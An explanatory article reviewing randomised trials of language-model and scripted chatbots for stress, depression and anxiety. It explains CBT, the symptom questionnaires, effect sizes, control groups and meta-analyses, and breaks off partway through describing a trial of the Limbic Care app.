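# Language-model chatbots for stress and mental health: what randomised trials against CBT tools show

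## What is being compared, and how is the difference measured?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text that writes its own replies instead of choosing them from a script. ChatGPT is the best-known example. People tell it about their worries, low moods and quarrels and get fluent, sympathetic answers, and several companies now sell LLM chatbots made specifically for psychological support. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is a structured talking therapy that uses set exercises to work on the links between thoughts, feelings and actions. Long before LLM chatbots, people could use CBT without a therapist through workbooks, websites and older chatbots with pre-written lines. Since 2025 a growing number of randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets which kind of help, have tested whether LLM chatbots relieve stress, depression and anxiety. Trials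 that compare a chatbot with CBT material can show whether generated conversation adds anything to the exercises, which trials against a waiting list cannot do.

Many people already use chatbots for emotional support, though estimates vary with the wording of the question. One in ten US adults do so, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the same February survey of 5,119 people by age: 20% of those under 30 do so, 13% of those aged 30 to 49, and 2% of those over 64. Among Americans aged 12 to 21, the share reached 19.2% in November 2025, up from 13.1% a year earlier, according to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). About as many had professional counselling, and 63% of the users had told nobody.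 British figures are higher, probably because the questions were broader. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which counted companionship and social interaction along with support, 33% of 2,028 people had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, but only 4% did so daily. In December 2025, 31% of regular LLM users in the UK reported seeking personal and emotional support, a category that included help with decisions, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026). Therapy is still not the main use of chatbots. Relationships and personal reflection make up 1.9% of messages in ChatGPT's own data, and the popular claim that therapy is the main use came from posts on online forums, as *ChatGPT really does offer mundane* points out.

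The right comparison depends on why people turn to chatbots for mental health support. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used general-purpose LLM assistants for this. The participants described therapy they could not afford, months on waiting lists, shame, and not wanting to wear out their friends. Most had first used the assistants for emails or schoolwork and gradually began using them for support. For people like them, the alternative to the chatbot may well be nothing, so a trial that compares it with no treatment answers their question. A health service that could offer a CBT workbook needs a trial that compares the chatbot with the workbook.

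### One worry, worked through

CBT goes back to the psychiatrist Aaron Beck, who held that distress comes from how people interpret events more than from the events themselves. *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (Sinha, Guttal and colleagues, 2026) describes his scheme as four linked parts: a trigger, an automatic thought, an emotion and a behaviour. In cognitive restructuring, a person writes down the distressing thought, tests it and replaces it with a fairer one.

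*Reframing unhelpful thoughts*, a self-help page from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), uses the example of an important task at work, which could be a presentation. The thought is "it will go wrong and everyone will think I'm a failure", the emotion is dread, and the behaviour might be putting off the slides until the night before, which makes a bad presentation more likely. The NHS method is "catch it, check it, change it". The person first notices the thought and recognises its type, here the habit of expecting the worst outcome. They then check it by asking how likely that outcome is, what the evidence for it is, what else could happen, and what they would tell a friend who thought this. Perhaps their last four presentations went adequately, although one drew a hard question. Finally, they replace the thought with one that fits those facts, such as "I've done this before and I've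 prepared", rather than an overly optimistic one such as "It will be a triumph". The NHS's *Thought record* sets out this process as seven prompts to fill in.

The other common exercise in the trials is behavioural activation. People with low mood tend to drop activities that gave them pleasure or a sense of achievement, which lowers their mood further. In this exercise, they schedule a few small activities of that kind and do them as planned, without waiting to feel like it.

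### From workbook to chatbot

A workbook provides printed prompts, and the reader has to supply the answers and the motivation to finish. Nobody notices if the answer under "evidence" only restates the original worry. A web course puts the same exercises into a sequence of lessons and can add reminders, mood charts and automatic feedback. The English guideline body NICE lists guided self-help first among treatments for less severe depression, ahead of group and individual CBT (*Discussing first-line treatments for less severe depression*, 2022). Guided self-help combines materials like these with occasional check-ins from a practitioner, so the ranking supports that combination more than the materials alone.

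A scripted chatbot takes the user through the exercise one message at a time, using rules or retrieval to choose from replies that people wrote in advance. Its designers know everything it can say, but a user who writes something they did not foresee gets a generic reply. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* (Im and Woo, 2025) places a hybrid type, such as Wysa and Youper, between scripted and generative systems. In these, software classifies what the user has written while rules control the conversation. The review covers 14 studies published up to March 2025. Ten were randomised trials, and only one of those tested a chatbot that the review classes as generative. Older headlines about "AI chatbots" for depression are therefore based almost entirely on studies of scripted or hybrid programs.

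An LLM chatbot can discuss the details of the user's situation, such as the presentation itself, the hard question from last time or the manager who frowns, but it can also drift away from the exercise. A workbook always has the "check it" step on the page, whereas an LLM reaches it only if its training or instructions lead it there. Sinha and colleagues tested whether models that know about CBT also apply it. Four open models scored between 75% and 96% on 220 multiple-choice questions from social-work licensing exams. In simulated counselling conversations, however, they tended to validate the user's feelings rather than test the thought. The model with the highest exam score did this most, choosing validation about 67% of the time and probing questions about 7%. The models were small and the users simulated, so these percentages do not transfer to commercial products, but any LLM without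 firm instructions could plausibly have the same weakness.

Purpose-built therapy chatbots are LLM products designed, prompted or trained to deliver psychological support, and their developers try to supply that firmness. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5.3, a general assistant, answered a message with an interpretation and a plan, while Ash, a purpose-built product, answered the same message by asking what made the person feel certain. One example can't show whether either approach leads to better outcomes. Du, Ren and colleagues (2025) note in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* that few studies have directly compared scripted and LLM chatbots.

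### The questionnaires

Almost every result in this field is a self-reported score. On the PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire), people rate from 0 to 3 how often each of nine symptoms of depression has bothered them over the past two weeks, for a total between 0 and 27. The GAD-7 (Generalized Anxiety Disorder scale) does the same for seven symptoms of anxiety, for a total between 0 and 21. Higher scores mean worse symptoms on both, and clinicians commonly read 10 or more as at least moderate symptoms.

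Stress has its own questionnaire, the ten-item Perceived Stress Scale (PSS-10), scored from 0 to 40. Respondents rate how often in the past month life has felt unpredictable, out of control or too much. Only two of the 14 studies in Im and Woo's review used it. Some trials instead use a single question, such as "How stressed do you feel right now?", answered from 0 to 10 before and after a session.

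The period a stress measure covers affects what a trial can detect. The PSS-10 covers the past month, so at the end of a one-week trial, three quarters of that period falls before the trial began, and even a helpful tool may barely change the score. A rating of current stress can change within ten minutes, but the change may last only a few hours.

### Turning scores into an effect size

In a hypothetical trial, half the participants use a chatbot for four weeks and the other half do not. The standard deviation of their GAD-7 scores, the usual measure of how widely scores spread around the average, is 4 points.

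| Group | Average GAD-7 at start | Average GAD-7 at end | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot | 12 | 8 | −4 |
| Control | 12 | 9 | −3 |

The within-group change divides one group's improvement by the standard deviation:

d (within) = (start − end) ÷ SD = (12 − 8) ÷ 4 = 1.0

The between-group effect size compares the two groups at the end:

d (between) = (control end − chatbot end) ÷ SD = (9 − 8) ÷ 4 = 0.25

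By the usual convention, from the statistician Jacob Cohen, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The controls improved by 0.75 without the chatbot, so only the remaining 0.25 of the chatbot group's improvement can be attributed to it. A press release can therefore report a large improvement while a journal table reports a small effect from the same trial, and both are correct. If scores follow a bell curve, about 60% of chatbot users end up below the average control, compared with 50% if the chatbot did nothing.

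In practice, the SD in the between-group formula pools both groups: the square root of ((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ − 2), where n is the size of each group and s its standard deviation. Hedges' g is d corrected for small samples, roughly d × (1 − 3 ÷ (4N − 9)), where N is the total number of people. With 20 people in each group, a d of 0.25 becomes a g of 0.245, so readers can treat the two as the same in all but tiny trials. Many papers subtract the other way round, so a negative number means the chatbot did better.

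A standardised effect size depends on the standard deviation (SD) used to calculate it. A one-point difference on the GAD-7 gives an effect size of 0.25 when the SD is 4 but 0.5 when the SD is 2, and a trial that admits only people within a narrow band of scores may well have a small SD. Within-group effect sizes are even harder to compare, because some researchers divide by the SD of individual changes instead. If start and end scores correlate at 0.8, the same four-point improvement in the chatbot group then gives an effect size of 1.58 instead of 1.0.

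### Why people improve without help

The invented controls' scores fell three points without treatment. Scores can fall this way because symptoms go up and down, people sign up in bad weeks, and many trials admit only those above a cut-off. An unusually high score tends to be followed by one closer to the average, which is called regression to the mean. Suppose scores in the population that a trial recruits from average 7, and two readings a month apart correlate at 0.6. People who score 12 on joining will average 7 + 0.6 × (12 − 7) = 10 a month later, a two-point improvement without any help.

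Control groups improve during trials. *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants in Digital-Based Psychological Intervention* (Tong, Ho and colleagues, 2023) pooled 11,803 controls from 107 trials of digital treatments for depression and found an improvement of 0.36 within eight weeks. Some controls received usual care or information, but people on waiting lists also improved, by 0.29 at 9 to 24 weeks. Tong and colleagues write that change during treatment can come from the treatment's specific effect, non-specific effects such as attention and expectation, spontaneous recovery, regression to the mean, and other events in people's lives. They cite an earlier meta-analysis of supportive therapy for depression that attributed nearly a third of the change to spontaneous recovery and nearly half to non-specific factors. *Placebo Effects in Psychotherapy* gives a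 similar figure of 35% for spontaneous variation in depression, based on trials with treatment, placebo and untreated groups.

The effect of expectation is the hardest part of the difference to remove. In a drug trial, the dummy pill looks like the real one, so patients do not know which they have, but participants in a chatbot trial know whether they have a chatbot. Those who hoped for the chatbot and got it may feel better as a result, and may also be more inclined to report that they do. They fill in the PHQ-9 themselves, so no outside assessor separates the two effects. Those who hoped for it but were put in the control group may rate their symptoms as worse, and both tendencies widen the measured difference between the groups.

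### Control groups, from easiest to hardest

A waitlist is the weakest comparison. People on it fill in the same questionnaires as the chatbot group and get the chatbot when the trial ends. If the chatbot group improves more, that shows the chatbot is better than waiting. *Appropriate controls for digital therapeutic clinical trials* explains that this design rules out regression to the mean, spontaneous recovery and the effect of repeated measurement as causes of the difference. Participants' expectation that the chatbot will help could still contribute to it.

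For therapy with human support, it is fairly well known how much comparison with a waitlist inflates the measured effect. *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* (Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues, 2024) compared 333 trials. Therapy had an effect size of 0.95 against waitlists and 0.63 against usual care, and the gap remained after adjustment for differences between the two sets of trials. The therapy groups improved by similar amounts in both sets, but the control groups improved by 0.37 on waitlists and 0.64 under usual care. Part of that difference arises because usual care can include real treatment. People on waitlists may also put off helping themselves because they know help is coming. People can improve on a waitlist and still improve less than they would have without one, so their improvement does not refute the idea that waiting does harm, contrary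 to what Tong and colleagues think.

People in a questionnaires-only group aren't promised a chatbot later, so they have less reason than people on a waiting list to put off seeking other help. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) included such a group alongside one that received ChatGPT. If a chatbot group improves more than a questionnaires-only group, that shows the whole package, including the novelty and the pleasure of getting something, helps more than the passage of time and filling in forms.

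Some control groups read an e-book about depression or write down their feelings each evening, which takes about as much time as using the chatbot and creates some expectation of benefit. If the chatbot group still improves more, the chatbot does more than reading or private writing. The label on a control group can hide important differences, since a table may list both an e-book of facts about depression and a CBT workbook full of exercises as "book". *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* lists the comparators in one meta-analysis of 18 chatbot trials from 2016 to 2024: five used waitlists, four used books, two gave no treatment and two gave usual care. The remaining five each used a different comparator, including an information page, daily emotion ratings and virtual-reality therapy.

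When a trial compares a chatbot with a structured CBT tool, both groups get the exercises but differ in the conversation around them. The CBT tool is an active comparator, meaning it is itself a real form of help, so a better result for the chatbot is evidence that generated conversation adds something. The chatbot may do better because its users finish the thought record more often than workbook users do, which is still a benefit. A general assistant can also serve as an active comparator, in which case the trial tests whatever the makers of a purpose-built product have added. *When a Placebo Is Not a Placebo* notes that comparisons with active controls generally yield smaller effects than comparisons with passive ones, so the differences in all these trials are likely to be small.

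A human therapist is the hardest comparison for a chatbot, and few researchers would design a trial to show that the chatbot does better. The usual hope is that it does nearly as well for far less money. Showing that it does nearly as well requires a non-inferiority trial.

### What "no significant difference" means

Most trials are superiority trials, which are designed to detect a difference large enough that chance would rarely produce it. When a trial finds no such difference, its abstract often describes the two treatments as comparable, but a small trial can easily miss a real difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.95 standard deviations, the typical gap between therapy and a waitlist, researchers need about 20 people in each group. For a difference of 0.25, they need about 250.

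*Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* pools two comparisons of a chatbot called MYLO with active conversational controls and reports no reliable difference in depression. The confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from −0.58 to 0.91. That range includes a medium advantage for one side and a large advantage for the other, so the data provide almost no evidence about whether the programs are equally good.

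To show that a chatbot is about as good as a workbook or a therapist, researchers have to set a margin beforehand, which is how much worse the chatbot could be and still be acceptable. If the margin is one GAD-7 point, or 0.25 standard deviations in the invented trial, the chatbot is non-inferior when the whole confidence interval rules out its being worse by more than that. Equivalence requires the interval to stay within the margin in both directions. With 50 people per group and identical averages at the end, the interval would run from about −0.39 to 0.39, which is too wide to show either. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled anxiety results from eight studies and 1,161 people and found a narrower interval of −0.15 to 0.09, which would fit within even a margin of 0.2.

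Researchers can abuse the margin by setting it too wide. If a workbook beats doing nothing by 0.3 and the researchers allow the chatbot to be worse by 0.5, a chatbot with no effect could pass. When participants drop out or never open the app they were given, the two groups' results also become more alike, which makes a difference harder to show and a lack of difference easier to show.

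## How much do chatbot users improve on average, and compared with what?

The best-known trial of an LLM chatbot for mental health tested Therabot, a purpose-built therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, recruited 210 adults in the United States through adverts on Meta's platforms. All had clinically significant symptoms of major depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 participants to four weeks of Therabot, with prompts to use it, and the other 104 to a waitlist.

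Both the Therabot group and the waitlist group improved. Gallagher (2026) reports in *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* that depression scores had fallen by 6.13 points with Therabot and 2.63 on the waitlist after four weeks, and by 7.93 and 4.22 after eight weeks. Therabot's advantage was therefore 3.5 points at four weeks and 3.7 at eight, which Heinz and colleagues converted into between-group effect sizes of 0.85 and 0.90. Effect sizes were 0.79 to 0.84 for anxiety and 0.63 to 0.82 for eating-disorder symptoms. By Cohen's convention, these are medium to large effects.

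To get an effect size of 0.85 from 3.5 points, the researchers must have divided by a standard deviation (SD) of about 4.1. The changes in individual participants' scores had a larger SD, about 6 points, and dividing by that gives 0.58. Either choice is defensible, but it affects how Therabot's result compares with those of other trials.

### Where the "51% reduction" comes from

The most widely quoted results of the Therabot trial are average reductions of 51% in depressive symptoms, 31% in anxiety symptoms and 19% in concerns related to eating disorders (Dartmouth, *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial*, 2026). These are changes within the group that used the chatbot, so they include any improvement that would have happened without it.

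Assuming both groups started with similar scores, people on the waitlist improved by about 22% if the 51% figure is for week four, or about 27% if it is for week eight. So roughly half of the 51% improvement came without Therabot. The remaining benefit is still substantial, about as large as the effects researchers find when they compare human-supported therapy with a waitlist.

The use of a waitlist partly explains that similarity. In Cuijpers and colleagues' comparison, the effect of therapy was a third smaller against usual care than against waitlists. If Therabot's effect shrank in the same proportion, it would fall from 0.85 to about 0.56. This is only a guess, because no trial has compared Therabot with usual care. The 0.85 result also comes from supervised use, in which research staff stepped in when they had concerns about a conversation.

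### A year with a chatbot for new parents

A larger and longer trial by Norell and colleagues, published in *JAMA Network Open*, found no benefit from Rosie, a generative chatbot for pregnant women and new mothers. According to Gallagher, they enrolled 400 people from racial and ethnic minority groups across 49 US states and the District of Columbia between October 2023 and December 2024. All were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Half received Rosie. The other half received a children's book every month through a book club and could contact the study staff if they wished.

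After 12 months, the chatbot group scored 0.10 points higher than the book club on the GAD-7 (confidence interval −0.77 to 0.96) and 0.23 points lower on the PHQ-9 (−1.05 to 0.59). These intervals rule out an advantage for Rosie of much more than one point on either questionnaire. The groups also did not differ reliably in emergency visits, postpartum check-ups, contraception or sleep. Among participants who were pregnant when they joined, the chatbot group reported 1.4 times as many pregnancy complications. Norell and colleagues did not find this difference in their analyses over time, and they suggest that greater awareness of symptoms, differences in reporting or chance could explain it.

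The participants had little room to improve. Half of them started with a PHQ-9 score of 3 or less and a GAD-7 score of 2 or less, so many of them could not have matched Therabot's 3.5-point gain. The trial did not require symptoms and accepted healthy volunteers, according to its registration as copied in Veeva's *Rosie the Chatbot*.

Rosie was not designed as therapy either. *Rosie, a Health Education Question-and-Answer Chatbot for New Mothers*, a pilot with 29 women, describes an app that uses a store of health information to answer questions about pregnancy, parenting and child development. Typical subjects are medication doses, breastfeeding, sleep and the signs of postpartum depression, according to the University of Maryland's *Pocket-sized support for new parents*. The answers might well reassure a worried parent, but they do not guide anyone through cognitive restructuring. *Rosie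 en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers* reports a pilot of a Spanish-language version with 30 mothers, who also had low scores at the start. It found no difference between the groups, but with 15 people in each, it was very unlikely to detect one.

In the main trial, 98.4% of the chatbot group asked Rosie at least one question, but this is a poor measure of how much they wanted to use it, because the study paid them 50 cents per question, up to $45. Those who used it more slept about half an hour longer, but their GAD-7 anxiety scores were 1.63 points higher. Anxious parents probably ask more questions, and the researchers warn against reading this as an effect of the chatbot.

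Chatbots can help new mothers who do have symptoms. 2 Minute Medicine's *Mental health chatbot Woebot shown to help with postpartum depression and anxiety* summarises a trial of Woebot, a CBT chatbot, in 184 women who had given birth in the previous six months and screened positive for symptoms. Women who used Woebot improved more than those on a waitlist within two weeks, and the effects were still large at six weeks. This trial differed from Rosie's in symptom severity, content, length and control group, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the difference in results.

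### Averages across many trials

A meta-analysis averages the effect sizes of many trials, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The main results of all the reviews below come from random-effects models, which assume that the true effect differs from trial to trial, as we would expect if one trial tests Therabot on depressed adults and another tests a breathing coach on students.

*Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots* (Sohn, Ha and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent meta-analysis. Its search of five databases found 39 randomised trials, published between January 2017 and October 2025, that compared any chatbot with any control group. On average, chatbot users improved more than control groups by 0.31 standard deviations for depression and 0.28 for anxiety. If the standard deviation of PHQ-9 depression scores in a typical trial is 5 points, 0.31 corresponds to about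 1.5 points on the 27-point scale.

*Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) included only trials of chatbots that deliver CBT techniques to adults who had at least mild symptoms at the start. Across its 29 trials, the effect was 0.55 for depression and 0.26 for anxiety. In the smaller number of trials that followed up one to six months later, the effect on depression was 0.32 and the effect on anxiety was no longer distinguishable from zero.

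Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) used even narrower inclusion rules in *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*. They kept ten trials with 1,301 participants and found an effect of 0.40 for depression and essentially none for anxiety. They repeated their search in August 2026 and found no more eligible trials.

*Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang et al., 2025) is the only meta-analysis that set out to pool trials of generative chatbots, including hybrids that combine generated and pre-written replies. Across its 14 trials, the average effect on all the negative outcomes measured, from depression to bad mood, was 0.30, with a confidence interval that only just excluded zero (0.004 to 0.59).

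In this table a positive number favours the chatbot, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Review | What it pooled | Depression | Anxiety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sohn and colleagues | 39 trials, any chatbot | 0.31 (0.17 to 0.46) | 0.28 (0.05 to 0.51) |
| Gong and colleagues | 29 trials, CBT chatbots | 0.55 (0.40 to 0.70) | 0.26 (0.14 to 0.37) |
| Yuan and colleagues | 10 trials, AI-based CBT chatbots | 0.40 (0.17 to 0.62) | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) |
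| Zhang and colleagues | 14 trials, generative and hybrid chatbots | 0.49 (0.03 to 0.96) | 0.43 (−0.18 to 1.03) |

Results for anxiety vary even more across older reviews. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* lists one pool of 32 studies with an effect of 0.29 on generalised anxiety, and another of 15 trials in young people with an effect of 0.06. For depression, every review finds a small to medium benefit.

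### What a prediction interval adds

Gong and colleagues' average effect of 0.55 has a confidence interval of 0.40 to 0.70. The interval shows the uncertainty about the average, and it would narrow as more trials were added. With enough trials it could become very narrow even if half of all chatbots worked very well and the other half did nothing. A health service planning to offer one particular chatbot to its patients needs to know how much the true effects vary around that average.

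A prediction interval estimates this. It gives the range in which the true effect of the next comparable trial would probably fall:

confidence interval = average ± t × SE

prediction interval = average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the average, t is a multiplier close to 2, and τ (tau) is the standard deviation of the true effects across trials. More trials reduce SE but do not change τ.

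For depression, Gong and colleagues report a 95% prediction interval from −0.13 to 1.23. Their confidence and prediction intervals imply a standard error of about 0.07 and a standard deviation of true effects across trials (τ) of about 0.32. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about one comparable trial in twenty would have a true effect of zero or worse, and about one in seven would have an effect below 0.2. So chatbots could help in most settings even though the interval includes zero, but a service can't count on getting the average result. For anxiety, the prediction interval runs from −0.15 to 0.67.

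The other pooled results are less reassuring. Yuan and colleagues report a prediction interval for depression of about −0.3 to 1.1. Sohn and colleagues do not report one, but the spread in their results implies roughly −0.5 to 1.2. For generative chatbots, Zhang and colleagues give −0.85 to 1.67 across all outcomes, which ranges from serious harm to a benefit larger than psychotherapy usually achieves. An average with an interval that wide is not useful for predicting the effect of any single product.

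Reviews also report I², the share of the variation between trial results that goes beyond what chance would produce. It was 78% for depression in Gong and colleagues' review, and 85% for depression and 94% for anxiety in Sohn and colleagues'. Gong and colleagues tried to reduce it by removing the five depression trials with the most outlying results. The effect rose to 0.65 and the prediction interval no longer included zero, which they present as a sign that the finding is robust and that future effects will be more consistent. The analysis doesn't support either claim, because removing the results that disagree will nearly always make the rest look consistent, and a future trial could turn out like one of the five.

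### Why the averages disagree

Sohn and colleagues found larger effects on depression in people with more severe symptoms at the start: 0.64 in people with a clinical condition, 0.34 in people with milder symptoms and 0.07 in trials that did not select for symptoms. This was their only subgroup comparison with a significant difference, and it fits the contrast between Therabot and Rosie. A floor effect is a more plausible explanation than regression to the mean, because someone who scores 3 on the PHQ-9 has almost nothing to gain from any treatment. Sohn and colleagues caution that regression to the mean may explain part of the pattern, but it cannot easily produce a difference between the groups in a randomised trial, since both regress towards the mean. Because Gong and colleagues excluded people without symptoms, their average should be higher than Sohn and colleagues'.

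However, reviews can classify the same trial differently. One trial offered 192 women who had recently given birth either Woebot or usual care. Sohn and colleagues class the women as non-clinical, Yuan and colleagues describe them as clinically diagnosed, and Gong and colleagues excluded the trial because the women had no symptoms beforehand. Gong and colleagues excluded a trial of the chatbot Vitalk among health workers in Malawi for the same reason. That trial is the largest in Yuan and colleagues' pool and has an effect of only 0.07.

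Sohn and colleagues compared the groups' scores at the end of each trial. Gong and colleagues compared changes since the start, which usually means dividing by the standard deviation (SD) of the changes. Where trials did not publish that SD, Gong and colleagues estimated it by assuming that start and end scores correlate at 0.85 for depression and 0.67 for anxiety. The SD of changes equals the SD of scores times √(2 × (1 − r)), where r is the correlation, so under these assumptions it is about 55% of the SD of scores for depression and 81% for anxiety.

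If those correlations held in every trial, Gong and colleagues' 0.55 for depression would become 0.30 on Sohn and colleagues' scale, and their 0.26 for anxiety would become 0.21. The true reductions are probably smaller, because many trials published their own SDs and changes can vary more than scores do, as they did in the Therabot trial. Still, a good part of the gap between a "small" and a "medium" effect on depression may come from the choice of SD.

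In these reviews, effects are often no larger against a waitlist than against another form of help, although they should be. Gong and colleagues found an effect on depression of 0.60 against active controls and 0.49 against passive ones, a difference that could be due to chance, and Yuan and colleagues found 0.53 against books, 0.19 against waitlists and 0.09 against conventional care.

Chatbots probably showed larger effects against books than against waitlists because the trials differed in other ways, since reading a book about depression is unlikely to help less than waiting. Yuan and colleagues' five trials with books had 312 participants, most of them students or other young adults. Their three waitlist trials had 814, more than half of them in the Malawian trial. The effect was 0.58 in young adults and 0.17 in the middle-aged, so the participants' ages may explain the large effects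 in the book trials. Reviewers also use the word "active" loosely. Gong and colleagues apply it to usual care and attention controls as well as other treatments, so an effect of 0.60 against "active" controls is not evidence that chatbots do better than a CBT workbook.

For anxiety, the effect was larger against passive controls (0.28) than against active ones (0.18), which is closer to what one would expect. The confidence interval for the comparison with active controls included zero.

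Some pooled analyses include chatbots that do not offer psychological support. Of the 14 trials in Zhang and colleagues' review, two tested chatbots that help people practise spoken English, two used ChatGPT to explain an operation or an anaesthetic to patients, and one gave people a 20-minute chat with Replika, a companion app. These trials met the inclusion rules because they measured anxiety or mood, but they are weak evidence about an app that guides people through thought records. The review reports 6,314 participants, but the sample sizes it lists for the 14 trials add up to about 2,400. The larger figure probably counts people once for each outcome.

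Zhang and colleagues also found that chatbots built for company and emotional support did much better than chatbots built for a task. They counted therapeutic exercises as a task, along with language lessons and medical information, so we can't tell from this finding whether conversation or CBT exercises help more.

Anxiety may improve less than depression because few of the chatbots include exposure, in which people gradually face what they fear. Exposure is a standard part of treatment for many anxiety disorders, but Yuan and colleagues found it in only one of their ten trials. The other chatbots mostly offered cognitive restructuring and behavioural activation, which suit depression better. This explanation is reasonable, but the trials did not test it.

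### Scripted and generative chatbots in one average

Most of the evidence in these reviews concerns scripted chatbots. Sohn and colleagues count 31 trials of retrieval-based programs and eight of generative ones, one of which combined both types. Pooled separately, the generative trials showed no significant effect on depression or anxiety. This is weak evidence against generative chatbots, because the average is imprecise with only eight trials and very different results. The difference between the two types was also not significant. A 2025 review of trials in adolescents and young adults, *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, reached a similar result. It found an overall effect on depression of 0.43, with reliable effects for retrieval-based and rule-based chatbots. The estimate for generative chatbots was possibly large but too uncertain to be significant.

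Yuan and colleagues found almost identical effects for retrieval-based chatbots (0.25) and generative ones (0.27), but only two trials tested generative chatbots. In Gong and colleagues' review, rule-based chatbots had slightly larger effects than AI-based ones, 0.59 against 0.52 for depression and 0.33 against 0.16 for anxiety, though the differences could be due to chance. The review's "AI-based" group includes programs that use machine learning only to interpret what the user types.

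An earlier meta-analysis, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of AI-based conversational agents* (2023), reported the opposite. It pooled 15 trials and found an effect on depression of 0.64, with generative systems doing better than others. Its search ended in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, so the generative systems it covered were mostly older and much weaker than today's LLMs.

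Reviewers disagree about which chatbots are generative. Sohn and colleagues classify XiaoE, a Chinese chatbot for students with depressive symptoms, as retrieval-based, while Yuan and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues classify it as generative. Sohn and colleagues classify XiaoNan, another Chinese chatbot, as generative, while Yuan and colleagues classify it as retrieval-based. When a subgroup has only two or eight trials, moving one trial to another subgroup can change the result.

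The subgroups come from different trials, with different participants and control groups, so a difference between them may not be due to the type of chatbot. Testing directly whether generated replies are better than scripted ones would require trials that randomise people between the two kinds of chatbot. Zhang and colleagues excluded any trial whose control group used a chatbot, so their average cannot show which kind is better.

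### Small trials and missing trials

Trials with disappointing results are less likely to be published, especially if they are small. This publication bias can make the published small trials show larger effects than the large ones, a pattern that Egger's test checks for. For depression, the test found this pattern in Sohn and colleagues' data (p = 0.002), in Yuan and colleagues' (p = 0.03) and in the review of young people (p = 0.02), but not in Gong and colleagues' (p = 0.34). None of the tests for anxiety found it.

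The pattern could also arise if small trials recruit people with worse symptoms or supervise them more closely, since either could make the chatbot work better. The trim-and-fill method, which estimates how many trials are missing and adds them back, added none in Yuan and colleagues' review or in the review of young people. This does not rule out publication bias, as Yuan and colleagues note.

The meta-analysis's average effect depends heavily on its small trials. It reports an overall effect of 0.40, but effects of only 0.25 for retrieval-based chatbots and 0.27 for generative ones, and no average of those two can be 0.40. The difference comes from how the trials are weighted. A random-effects model gives small trials nearly as much weight as large ones when results vary a lot, whereas the subgroup figures are consistent with a model in which large trials dominate. Weighting all the trials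 the second way gives an overall effect of about 0.26, which is the better estimate for anyone who trusts the large trials more.

The trials also have problems that publishing every result would not fix. Sohn and colleagues judged 35 of their 39 trials to be at high risk of bias, mostly because participants rated their own symptoms and knew which group they were in. More than half of the trials also reported no systematic safety monitoring. Gong and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as low for both outcomes at the end of treatment, and as very low for anxiety at follow-up. Yuan and colleagues also rated it low, but they point to psychotherapy research in which self-reports did not necessarily exaggerate the effect. In Gong and colleagues' review, the depression trials at low risk of bias had the largest average effect, 0.78. This is some evidence that poor methods did not produce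 the whole benefit, but it comes from only four trials.

Dropout is harder to dismiss. In 16 of Gong and colleagues' 29 trials, the researchers analysed only the people who finished. If people who found the chatbot useless didn't fill in the last questionnaire, the remaining users would look better than the full group assigned to the chatbot. For the Malawian trial, Sohn and colleagues list 836 participants, but Yuan and colleagues could use data from only 487 of them, 201 in the chatbot group and 286 on the waitlist. If the two groups started out equal in size, the chatbot group lost 85 more people.

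## Does a language model add anything to the same CBT material?

Few of the trials behind those averages gave both groups the same CBT exercises and changed only the delivery. One that did, *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 540 adults to Limbic Care, a purpose-built therapy chatbot from the London company Limbic, or to a digital workbook with the same CBT course.

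### The app and its matching workbook

The researchers recruited US adults in mid-2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants needed a GAD-7 score of at least 7 or a PHQ-9 score of at least 9, and could not be in therapy. The registered cut-offs were one point higher, which the researchers attributed to an error in carrying out the protocol. They gave 322 people the app and 218 the workbook, which gave them more app users to study. For six weeks they encouraged everyone to use their material four times a week. They paid participants for completing weekly questionnaires but not for using the app or workbook.

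Participants in both groups chose a course on low mood, worry or sleep problems. In the app, each course has short lessons and exercises, and an LLM conducts the exercises, such as thought records and behavioural activation, as a dialogue.

The app also has two features that the workbook lacks. "Let's Chat" is an open conversation in which the LLM responds sympathetically to what the user says. A guided session is more like a therapy appointment. The app asks about a problem the user brings, then recommends a suitable exercise with the help of classifiers (models trained to sort text into categories).

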